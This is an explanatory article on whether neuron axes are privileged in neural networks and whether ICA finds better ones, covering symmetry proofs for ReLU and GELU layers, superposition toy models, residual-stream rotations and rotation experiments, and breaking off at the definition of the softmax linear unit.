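# Whether the neuron basis is privileged in neural networks, and whether independent component analysis finds a better one

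## Neurons, directions and what makes a basis privileged

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. For a given input, this list is the layer's activation vector, and each entry is the activation of one neuron. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks, has to break these vectors into parts that can be understood separately. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares this task to reading a compiled program that has lost its variable names. The reader must first work out which parts of memory hold which quantity.

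Single neurons are the obvious candidates for those parts, but the same activation vector can be described using other axes. The neuron basis, or standard basis, uses one axis for each neuron's activation. Researchers disagree about whether these axes are special, or "privileged", and whether a statistical method, independent component analysis (ICA), can find better ones. They disagree partly because "privileged" covers several different claims, and partly because they test those claims at different places in the network.

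### A layer of two neurons

A linear layer with two inputs and two neurons might compute 2x₁ − x₂ in the first neuron and x₁ + x₂ in the second. For the input (1, 1), its activation vector is (1, 2).

We can leave the point where it is and rotate the axes so that the first runs along (0.8, 0.6) and the second along (−0.6, 0.8). These two vectors have length one and are at right angles. To get the point's coordinate along each axis, we multiply entry by entry and add: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2 for the first, and −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1 for the second. So the point is (1, 2) in the neuron basis and (2, 1) in the rotated one. Its distance from the origin is √5 in both, because rotation preserves lengths and angles.

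A later layer can produce the same output after the rotation if its weights are rotated too. With weights 3 and 1 on the original two neurons, the output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. With weights 3 and −1 on the rotated coordinates, it is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) give the general case in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. For a linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and a rotation O, W₂O⁻¹OW₁x equals W₂W₁x. A single neuron in such a network could therefore represent almost anything without the output changing.

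### Features, and why neurons mix them

Suppose the input (1, 1) encodes the French word *maisons*, "houses". The direction (0.8, 0.6) represents how plural a word is, and (−0.6, 0.8) represents how French it is. Two units of "plural" plus one unit of "French" add up to (1, 2), the vector above. A feature is usually understood in this way, as a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) expresses the activation vector as a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x is how strongly that feature is present. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. There, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". A feature may be a complicated function of the input, but the step from features to activation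 vector has to be linear.

"Feature" is hard to define. A definition that counts any function of the input would include arbitrary mixtures such as "car or cat", which Olah finds unsatisfactory. Limiting features to properties humans can understand would exclude anything a network has learned that people have not. He leans towards defining features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, but admits that this is fuzzy. In most work on the neuron basis, researchers still assume that features are directions and debate which directions matter.

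In the example, neither neuron matches a feature. The second neuron's activation rises by 0.6 for each unit of "plural" and by 0.8 for each unit of "French". In the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a neuron "fires" when its activation is positive. By that definition, this neuron would fire on both English plurals and French singulars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mention a real neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They cannot rule out a deep link between paws and the fronts of cars, but think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated features together.

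Rotating the axes of the two-neuron layer by about 37 degrees gives each feature its own coordinate. No rotation can do this under superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, arranged as two opposed pairs. At 90% it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference does little harm when features rarely occur together, and a later nonlinearity can filter out some of it.

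Let W be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. A representation is in superposition when WᵀW is not invertible, which is always the case when there are more features than dimensions. Real layers have far more room for superposition than a two-dimensional space does. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

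Polysemanticity is something people observe in neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis about why it occurs. The difference matters for ICA because, if features merely sit at an angle to the neurons, a better basis exists and ICA might find it. If superposition is the cause, then according to *Softmax Linear Units* no basis makes the activations interpretable, and ICA has the same limit as the neuron basis.

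### Three places to look in a transformer

Nearly all of the recent argument concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and adds its result back. Each block of the network contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the stream after block i as r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾, the old stream plus the attention output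 and the MLP output.

The MLP multiplies the stream vector by an input matrix, which typically expands it to about four times as many entries. It then applies an elementwise nonlinearity, a function that acts on each entry separately. The simplest is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of the nonlinearity are the MLP activations. An output matrix then combines the activations into a vector of the stream's width, which is the MLP output.

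| Site | Number of entries | What produces it | Comes straight after an elementwise nonlinearity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | About four times the stream's width | The nonlinearity inside the MLP | Yes |
| MLP output | The stream's width | A linear mix of the MLP activations | No |
| Residual stream | The stream's width | The sum of the token's embedding and all outputs so far | No |

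Authors have used the word "neuron" for the coordinates of all three vectors. *Softmax Linear Units* counts only the MLP activations as privileged, not embeddings, attention vectors or the residual stream. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) likewise gives little reason to expect features in the residual stream to line up with the neuron basis. But de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) study the residual stream in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* and call its units neurons.

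The choice of site can change a result by orders of magnitude. Earlier work had used MLP outputs as the neuron baseline for judging learned features. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of internal units that suffice to produce a given behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. When they used MLP activations instead of outputs, the circuits for subject-verb agreement shrank by a factor of about 100. Neurons therefore scored poorly in the older comparisons partly because those comparisons used MLP outputs, whose coordinates nobody had strong reason to think special.

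### Four claims behind one word

In the first sense of "privileged", the architecture breaks rotational symmetry. An elementwise nonlinearity does this because its effect depends on the axes. The singular *maison* is (−0.6, 0.8) in the neuron basis and (0, 1) in the rotated one, and a ReLU changes the first pair of numbers but not the second. Olah compares this to a processor whose instructions act on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to store one thing per byte. According to *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), the activation function determines the privileged basis, which is not necessarily the standard basis of individual neurons.

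A second claim is that the trained network's activations actually line up with the axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls a representation basis-aligned if every feature direction has a single non-zero entry, and partially basis-aligned if every direction has only a few. The architecture only encourages this alignment. Superposition works against it, and Elhage and colleagues warn that features often don't align even when the basis is privileged in the first sense.

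Alignment can also appear where the architecture gives no reason for it. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a 200-million-parameter model. Layers read and write the residual stream through linear maps, so in theory a large feature should spread thinly over all of the stream's coordinates. Instead, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values, and the heavy tails in the activation distribution vanished when the researchers applied a random rotation. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales each weight's update separately. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a small language model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent shows no such effect.

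Another claim is that separately trained networks find the same axes, apart from the order of the neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) calls this the convergent basis hypothesis and contrasts it with the arbitrary basis hypothesis. This claim does not follow from the second claim, because two networks could each give every feature its own neuron and still learn different features.

Brown and colleagues came close to showing such a split in image classifiers. They randomly rotated the early layers of a trained network, froze them, and retrained the rest. The later layers could not undo the rotation, and the error rose about as much as if the early layers had never been trained. The network therefore depended on its axes, but the test does not show that each feature lies along one, so it supports the second claim only indirectly. When they paired the neurons of independently trained networks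 as closely as possible, the correlation stayed far from 1 at every width. For all but the narrowest networks, it was lower than between two untrained ones.

The last claim, that single axes carry meanings a person can state, most interests people who want to interpret a network. De Varda and colleagues separate this question from whether different networks converge on the same axes. For twelve pairs of language models, they matched each unit in one model's residual stream to the unit in the other's that correlated with it best. On sentences held back from the matching, the correlation averaged 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small, but the original axes correlated better in all twelve pairs. Axes that recur across networks can still mix meanings. For example, two networks could both learn the neuron that mixes "plural" with "French", and no single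 label would describe the axis they share.

The same researchers did find that the original axes track linguistic features such as grammaticality better than random rotations do. A rotation chosen to fit those features did far better. But the researchers already knew the features when they fitted it, and a method for exploring an unfamiliar network has to work without that knowledge.

### What ICA and sparse autoencoders are for

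ICA, one such method, takes a large collection of unlabelled activation vectors and proposes new axes for them. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, reason that a meaningful direction in a language model often activates strongly on only a small set of contexts, whereas a typical random direction blends many things, so its values are closer to a bell curve. ICA looks for the directions along which the data least resemble a bell curve. It finds at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, and they need not be perpendicular in the original space. Researchers had already used ICA on images and brain scans. Liu and Han argue that interpretability researchers have underrated it, partly because earlier attempts relied on off-the-shelf implementations that often fail on the activations of large language models.

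A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and is trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. Unlike a basis, the dictionary can have more directions than the space has dimensions, so an SAE is the natural tool if superposition is real. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) describes training one on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises total activity in the dictionary, so that only a very small fraction of the entries are active for any given token. Training SAEs at scale takes a lot of computing power. According to Liu and Han, Gemma Scope, a public collection of hundreds of SAEs, took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. An SAE's reconstruction also leaves an error that no dictionary entry explains, whereas a full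 change of basis loses no information.

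## The symmetry argument for the neuron basis

Some architectures provably make a layer's axes special. The proof starts with a layer whose axes are not special, then shows what adding a nonlinearity changes.

### Linear layers have no preferred axes

For any rotation O, replacing W₁ with OW₁ and W₂ with W₂O⁻¹ leaves the output of the linear network f(x) = W₂W₁x unchanged. The function therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of hidden neurons to another.

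The derivation only requires O to have an inverse, so O could also be a matrix that stretches or shears the space. Elhage and colleagues apply this to word embeddings in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If we multiply every embedding by a random matrix M and the following weights by M⁻¹, the model behaves identically, even though the embeddings' coordinates, lengths and angles have all changed. Two features at right angles in one version may be nearly parallel in another.

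### What a ReLU changes

Adding a ReLU between the matrices gives f(x) = W₂ReLU(W₁x). If an input produces z = W₁x = (2, −1), the ReLU sets the negative entry to zero and outputs (2, 0). If we first rotate z by 45 degrees, it becomes about (2.12, 0.71). Both entries are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (2, −1) instead of (2, 0).

No choice of second matrix can fix this. Consider two inputs that give z = (1, −2) and z = (0, −3). The original layer turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 0). After the rotation they are (2.12, −0.71) and (2.12, −2.12), and the ReLU turns both into (2.12, 0). Since the two outputs are now identical, no later layer can recover the difference between the inputs.

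Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear changes of coordinates can be made before a nonlinearity σ and undone by another linear map after it. These are the invertible matrices A that have a partner B such that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. The next weight matrix can absorb the inverse of B, so the network computes the same function as before. For the ReLU, A can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. For example, swapping the entries of (2, −1) gives (−1, 2), which the ReLU turns into (0, 2), and swapping back gives the correct (2, 0). Tripling the second entry can also be undone. Flipping the sign of the first entry can't, because the ReLU turns the resulting −2 into 0.

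To see why A cannot mix neurons, suppose that one new neuron has input az₁ + bz₂, where a and b are both nonzero. As z₁ increases slightly from 1, ReLU(z₁) on the right-hand side rises at a constant rate, whatever z₂ is. On the left-hand side, the new neuron's output changes at rate a if the sum is positive and stays at zero if the sum is negative. A large enough change in z₂ reverses the sign of the sum, which changes the rate on the left but not on the right, so the two sides cannot be equal for every z. A version of this proof covers any nonlinear elementwise function that is differentiable except at a few points.

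Godfrey and colleagues also show that the neuron axes can be identified solely from the changes allowed in a ReLU layer. Reordering and positive rescaling map each neuron axis onto a neuron axis, and any finite set of rays that all these changes map onto itself must lie along the axes.

### Smooth and gated units

Other nonlinearities also rule out mixing, but they differ in which rescalings they allow. GELU, which many transformers use, is a smooth relative of the ReLU. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), it allows only reordering. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 multiplies a GELU's output by about 2.3, but doubling it from −1 to −2 multiplies the output by about 0.29, so no single correction in the next matrix could undo both changes.

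Many newer transformers use gated units, in which each MLP activation is the product of a "gate" passed through a nonlinearity and a linear "value". *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) shows that the units of SwiGLU, a common gated design, can swap places but cannot in general rotate into one another. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that the value branch can also be rescaled by any non-zero number, because the output matrix can divide by the same number.

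| Between the two weight matrices | Changes of coordinates that the weights can absorb |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any invertible change, including every rotation |
| ReLU | Reordering, and rescaling by positive numbers |
| GELU or sigmoid | Reordering only |
| Gated unit | Reordering of gate and value together, and rescaling of the value by any non-zero number |

Because of these rescalings, an activation of 10 in one ReLU neuron is not necessarily "stronger" than an activation of 1 in another. A change of scale could reverse their order without changing the network's output. In a gated unit even the sign is arbitrary, so saying that a neuron "fires" when its activation is positive could give opposite answers for two networks that compute the same function. Training may still favour some scales. Godfrey and colleagues note that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduces the freedom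 to rescale, and that their theory leaves out such effects.

### The residual stream

The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity of its own. To rotate it by a matrix Q, we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding, by Q on the left. We multiply every matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ, the inverse of Q, on the right. A reading matrix W that used to compute Wh from the stream vector h now computes WQᵀQh, which equals Wh. The MLP neurons receive the same inputs as before, so we can rotate the stream without changing the neurons.

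All layers have to share the same rotation. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that using a different rotation at each layer would require an extra matrix on the path between layers, where an ordinary transformer has only addition.

The stream does pass through normalisation, which keeps the vectors that each layer reads at a steady size. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length, so rotation doesn't change it. In the two-neuron layer, the point's coordinates were (1, 2) on the neuron axes and (2, 1) on the rotated axes, and both pairs have a root mean square of about 1.58. *ARO* (2026) uses this fact to show that a transformer with RMSNorm computes exactly the same function after the same rotation is applied to all the matrices that read from or write to the stream.

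LayerNorm, the older method, first subtracts the mean of the entries. On the neuron axes, this turns (1, 2) into (−0.5, 0.5), which is (−0.1, 0.7) on the rotated axes. But subtracting the mean from the rotated coordinates (2, 1) gives (0.5, −0.5), a different point. Subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so rotating before or after LayerNorm always gives the same result only if the rotation keeps or reverses that direction.

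LayerNorm thus singles out only the all-ones direction, which is not a neuron axis. A large model's stream has thousands of dimensions, so it keeps nearly all its freedom to rotate. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how SliceGPT, a method for shrinking language models, removes even this exception by moving the mean subtraction into neighbouring matrices and using RMSNorm instead. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) finds that the hidden vectors of trained models are already almost perpendicular to the all-ones direction, so the subtraction may do little in practice.

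Both kinds of normalisation usually end by multiplying each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. According to the single-author preprint *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026), if the gains stay where they are and differ between coordinates, the only remaining symmetries of an RMSNorm stream are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. For a LayerNorm stream, they are reordering the coordinates and flipping all the signs together. In tests on seven models, these permitted changes moved the output scores by at most 0.00013, while flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved them by 105.8.

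In most transformers, this apparent privileged basis reflects how the weights are stored. The next matrix can absorb the gains without changing the function, and the stream can then be rotated freely. Sweeney's result matters more to people who publish lists of coordinates, because coordinate 17 in one copy of a model may be coordinate 203 with its sign flipped in another copy that behaves identically. The exception is a design that normalises a layer's output just before adding it to the stream. The gains then act directly on the stream, with no matrix to absorb them, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* shows that a rotation does change the function.

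A network's architecture can also have a symmetry that training breaks. For example, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected that the Adam training algorithm caused the extreme coordinates they found in the residual stream. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains transformers less well when it works in rotated parameter coordinates, while a ResNet-50 image classifier is barely affected. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites research in which removing the outlier coordinates significantly lowered performance. The symmetry argument can therefore show that the architecture gives the residual stream no reason to have special axes, but it cannot show that a trained stream has none.

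### An incentive to align

The proof shows that the axes of the MLP activations are special, but Elhage and colleagues stress that this only makes features more likely to align with those axes and doesn't guarantee it.

The layer that encodes French words shows where the incentive comes from. A purely French, singular word was (−0.6, 0.8) on the neuron axes. A ReLU turns this into (0, 0.8), which contains 0.64 units of "French" and 0.48 units of "plural", so the singular word now looks half plural. If "French" had its own neuron, the ReLU would have passed it on intact.

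This disadvantage disappears if the ReLU's inputs are never negative, because a ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. When Elhage and colleagues gave a small network a hidden ReLU layer that its task did not need, training raised the neurons' biases (constants added before the nonlinearity) until the ReLU's inputs were always positive and the layer behaved linearly. The pressure to align with the neuron basis therefore depends on whether the task needs the nonlinearity.

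### When superposition wins

Having more features than neurons creates the opposing pressure. Elhage and colleagues studied this first in a network without a privileged basis. The network compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and rebuilds the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The hidden layer has no nonlinearity, so replacing W with OW, for any orthogonal matrix O, leaves the output unchanged. The experiment can show how many features the network stores, but not whether they align with neurons.

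Without the final ReLU, the network's error behaves roughly like

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and Iᵢ is its importance, the weight that training gives to errors on it. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is the interference between features whose directions are not perpendicular. In a linear network, this interference always outweighs the benefit of representing extra features, but the final ReLU can reduce it. If feature i is present alone at full strength, its interference with feature j becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². Features that point in opposite directions then do not interfere, and a negative bias can cancel small positive overlaps.

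The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. The network can drop one feature, or it can store both in opposite directions, as +1 and −1, which fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each feature appears on 10% of inputs, dropping one causes errors on 10% of inputs, while storing both causes errors on about 1%. Elhage and colleagues varied how rare the features were and how important the second one was. Depending on these settings, the network ignored the second feature, stored both, or stored only the second, with sharp transitions between these outcomes.

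They then added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which gives it a privileged basis. The new network had five neurons and ten features, each less important than the last. At each level of sparsity they trained 1,000 copies and examined the one with the lowest error.

| How often each feature is present | Neurons with a single feature | What the other neurons hold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | – |
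| 20% to 50% | 3 | Three features in two neurons |
| 15% | 2 | Five features in three neurons |
| 12% | 1 | Six features in four neurons |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | Eight features in five neurons |
| 4% or less | 0 | Ten features, each on its own pair of neurons |

When features were common, the incentive was strong enough that each neuron represented a single feature, and the network ignored the five least important features. As features became rarer, the network represented more of them, until no neuron represented only one. The neuron axes still shaped the result. In the sparsest case, each feature used a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. A feature in superposition can therefore still be described simply in terms of neurons, even when every neuron represents several features.

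That task didn't require the hidden ReLU, so the researchers designed a task that did. The network had to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, using 40 neurons. The direct method computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features without superposition. When features were present at least 30% of the time, every neuron responded to a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons responded to more than one feature, and at 0.1% all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

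Many of the mixed neurons in between had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Their strongest activations seemed to represent a single feature, while their weaker ones did not, a pattern researchers had already seen in language models. In some neurons, this uneven mixing was useful. One neuron had input weights of 2 and −½ for two features, and output weights of ½ and 2 for the same two features. When the first feature equals 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to that feature's output but a spurious 4 to the other's. When the second feature equals −1, the activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to that feature's output and only a spurious ¼ to the first's. A separate neuron suppressed the large error, and the output ReLU removed what remained.

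Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. In their experiments they chose the number of features, how often each occurred and how much it mattered, and nobody knows these quantities for a language model. They argue that many language features are extremely rare. For example, a person with a modest public profile probably appears in fewer than one in a million tokens. If the toy results carry over, most neurons in a language model should be mixed, and only common or important features should have their own neurons.

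### Axes for computation and axes for meaning

Godfrey and colleagues suggested that their symmetry result might justify the habit of interpreting single neurons, and they tested the idea on image networks with and without a final ReLU. The proof alone cannot justify this habit, because the permitted changes of coordinates depend only on the nonlinearity. A ReLU therefore picks out the same axes in a trained network as in one with random weights, whose neurons have no meaningful interpretation. The axes are also the same whether a neuron responds to both cats and cars or only to cats.

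The next layer's weight matrix can also take any weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, so a feature that several neurons compute together may be available only as a combination of those outputs. The proof shows that the network computes its nonlinear steps neuron by neuron, and a full account of the computation has to include those steps. But the variables that a person would name may not correspond to individual neurons.

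Under superposition, some features must share an axis, because no basis, including the one ICA finds, has enough axes to give each feature its own. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) proposes using sparse coding instead of a basis. Sparse coding represents each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary that has more directions than the layer has dimensions. If at most K of N features are present at once, they can in principle be recovered from a layer of M dimensions when M exceeds roughly K log(N/K). With a million features and 50 present at a time, that is about 500 dimensions, up to a constant factor.

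Their approach depends on assumptions that are not yet consistent with each other. The theorem they use to argue that networks represent features linearly requires as many dimensions as features, but superposition means having fewer dimensions than features. They acknowledge this conflict. Finding the sparsest description is also computationally hard in general, and they report that simple sparse autoencoders fall short of the best possible recovery. They also assume that a mixture of two features is always harder to interpret than either alone. This is plausible for "elephant or ball", but someone who doubts that a network has a fixed list of true features need not accept it.

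### Interpretation without coordinates

A more radical position is that an interpretation should not depend on coordinates at all. The forum post *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* allows any reversible change in how each layer's state is described, including nonlinear changes such as switching to polar coordinates. The layer functions change to compensate, so the network's behaviour stays the same. Only properties that stay the same under every such change would count as the network's own structure.

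Few properties survive if every change of coordinates is permitted. Near any given input, the only one is the number of independent directions that a layer passes on. A layer might take in 512 numbers but produce an output that depends on only 22 summary values. Over the whole space, the topology of the sets of inputs that produce the same output also survives, such as whether a set forms a loop or a line. The post estimates that the low-dimensional summaries would account for a bit less than half of interpretability, with topology adding a little more. Sparsity does not survive, because one can always choose coordinates in which the layers look sparse, so one learns nothing about the network by finding it. The post concludes that interpretability needs some restriction on the permitted changes, and considers the data, the random starting weights and the training process as possible sources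 of one.

One reader replied that activation functions already supply a preferred basis. The author answered that this holds only if we restrict ourselves in advance to linear changes of coordinates, because a ReLU no longer picks out any axes in nonlinear coordinates. That is correct, but the restriction is not arbitrary. Each layer applies a weight matrix, which is a linear map, to the previous layer's activations, and the usual definition of a feature as a direction is also linear. The network has no such direct access to the polar coordinates of its activations.

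Another commenter proposed allowing only changes that leave the result expressible as a neural network. Mathematicians have proved that the function a ReLU network computes determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling, the same freedom as in the symmetry argument, unless a network with fewer parameters could compute the same function. Such exceptions are vanishingly rare in principle, but the commenter suspected that training pushes real networks towards them, since engineers can often delete many weights from a trained network with little effect. The theorems also apply only when two networks compute exactly the same function, so they do not rule out a change of basis that alters the output slightly.

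## Experiments that rotate or rebuild the network

If trained networks use the axes along which their nonlinearities act, rotating a layer's values just before the nonlinearity should impair the network. Applying the nonlinearity along different axes should also make the representation align with those axes. Researchers have tested both predictions. They have also built an activation function that more strongly encourages representations to align with single neurons, and investigated why the residual stream has special axes even though it has no nonlinearity of its own.

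### Rotating a trained layer

Brown and colleagues trained a Myrtle-CNN, a small image classifier, to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They then rotated the first layer's pre-activations, the values that enter the nonlinearity, by multiplying them by a random orthogonal matrix. The next layer could have undone a rotation applied after the nonlinearity. They froze the first layer and retrained all the later ones on the same images. Then they rotated the second layer, froze the first two and retrained the rest, and continued in this way through the network.

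Retraining did not recover the lost accuracy, and the loss grew as the rotations extended to later layers. Rotating and freezing only one layer at a time also raised the error, more so for deeper layers. Rotating the first few layers did less harm, but earlier research had already found that random features can replace the early layers of a vision network with little loss of accuracy.

Random, untrained layers raised the error about as much as rotated layers did, which is the most informative comparison. A rotated layer keeps everything the trained layer computed before the nonlinearity, including all distances and angles between inputs. If it did little better than a random layer, much of the benefit of training those layers must have come from where the nonlinearity cuts the space.

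That finding is about computation and doesn't settle what the neurons mean, since a rotation would disrupt a neuron that mixes "plural" with "French" as much as one for "French" alone. The experiment also used random rotations, which mix every neuron with every other, so it doesn't rule out that a carefully chosen basis would work as well as the original. Brown and colleagues' own comparison of separately trained networks suggests that many different sets of axes give the same accuracy.

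### Training towards or away from a reference network

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested the value of particular axes without rotating the network. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, 100 with the AlexNet architecture and 80 with MyrtleCNN. They trained each network both to classify images and to make one of its layers either as similar as possible to the same layer of a reference network or as different as possible. They measured similarity with SoftMatch, a score that depends on how well individual neurons in the two networks correspond.

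After 20 passes through the training data, the networks that had to match the reference classified images more accurately than those that had to differ from it. This held for every layer (p < 10⁻⁴ each time), and the gap widened with depth. Srivastava and colleagues see the results as support for their hypothesis that privileged axes help performance in networks with nonlinear activation functions.

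The training penalty could explain the gap even if all axes were equally good. A network that must imitate a trained reference receives extra information about a good solution, while a network that must avoid the reference has a goal that may conflict with classification. SoftMatch reflects both how single neurons are tuned and what the whole population represents. A network can therefore lower its score by using different axes or by discarding information that the reference uses, and discarding that information would reduce accuracy.

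A better control would train some networks to match a randomly rotated copy of the reference layer. The copy contains the same information in the same geometry, so any difference in accuracy would have to come from the axes. This control would need to use pre-activations, because rotating ReLU outputs produces negative numbers that no ReLU layer can match. A group of networks trained without the extra objective would show whether imitation helps, avoidance hurts, or both. The published abstract reports neither control and does not give the size of the gap. The result is therefore compatible with privileged axes, but it adds little to the evidence from rotation.

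### Moving the nonlinearity

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, George Bird reversed Brown and colleagues' design by moving the nonlinearity and checking whether the representation followed. Bird started with tanh, an S-shaped function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Networks normally apply it to each neuron separately. Bird applied it along a set of chosen directions bᵢ instead:

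σ(x) = Σᵢ tanh(x·bᵢ) bᵢ.

The function finds the coordinate of x along each direction, squashes it, and adds the results together. For the vector (1, 2), ordinary tanh gives about (0.76, 0.96). If the chosen directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the coordinates are 2 and 1, which tanh squashes to about 0.96 and 0.76. Converted back to the neuron axes, the output is about (0.31, 1.19). The full version treats the positive and negative halves of an axis as separate directions, so a rotated tanh for 24 neurons has 48 directions, though it can use more or fewer.

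Bird trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR images. The compressed middle layer had only 10 or 24 neurons in the networks shown. To isolate the effect of the activation function, Bird avoided normalisation, regularisation and the Adam optimizer, and drew the starting weights from a distribution with no preferred direction. In the main tests, no activation function came before the middle layer, so any clustering there had to come from the learned weights.

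The measurement works like a spotlight sweeping around a dark, dusty room:

1. Choose two of the activation function's directions, b₁ and b₂, which define a plane.
2. Point the spotlight along b₁ and turn it through a full circle in that plane. Bird obtains the necessary rotation matrix from the antisymmetric matrix ½(b₁b₂ᵀ − b₂b₁ᵀ), by rescaling and exponentiating it.
3. Run a set of test images through the network and scale each activation vector to length one.
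4. At each angle, count the share of vectors whose dot product with the spotlight's direction is at least 0.9. These are the vectors within about 26 degrees of it.
5. Plot this share against the angle, and repeat for every pair of directions.

If the activations cluster around the chosen directions, the share peaks each time the spotlight passes one of them, which is every 90 degrees when the axes are perpendicular. Dips at those angles mean that fewer activations lie near the directions than between them, and a flat line means that the activations are spread evenly.

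After training, the shares rose and fell with the activation function's directions, whereas before training they were low and showed no such pattern. For one network with 10 neurons, Bird repeated the measurement using random directions and then the ordinary neuron axes, and neither produced a clear signal. The alignment moved with the activation function, which is good evidence that ordinary networks align with their neurons because their activation functions act on neurons.

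But the activations did not always move towards the chosen directions. When Bird used 25 evenly spaced directions in 24 dimensions, the activations of the small autoencoders lay as far from the directions as possible, while those of the large ones aligned with them. With 96 directions in 24 dimensions, the activations again avoided them, but so loosely that the pattern appeared only when Bird widened the spotlight to about 53 degrees on each side. Bird suggests that avoidance may let a network represent more. A layer of n neurons has 2n directions along its axes but 2ⁿ diagonal directions between them, or 20 and 1,024 for 10 neurons. So an activation function can shape a representation without giving each feature its own axis.

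Clustering also reveals little about what a direction represents. In some planes, the peaks contained about 90% of the dataset, and a direction shared by nearly all images cannot distinguish between them. Bird therefore also examined individual classes along a few hand-picked directions. One gave negative values for ships and aeroplanes and positive values for frogs, horses and deer, which Bird interprets as a contrast between water or sky and woodland. Another seemed to respond to eyes, and perhaps to car headlights. Bird describes these results as preliminary, and some neurons showed no such pattern. With only ten class labels, many other interpretations would fit equally well.

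### An activation function that favours single neurons

Elhage and colleagues tried to make the neurons of language models easier to interpret by strengthening the incentive to align. In *Softmax Linear Units*, they replaced the GELU, which is approximately x × sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid produces a number between 0 and 1, so a GELU scales each neuron's input by a factor that depends only on that input. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

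SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

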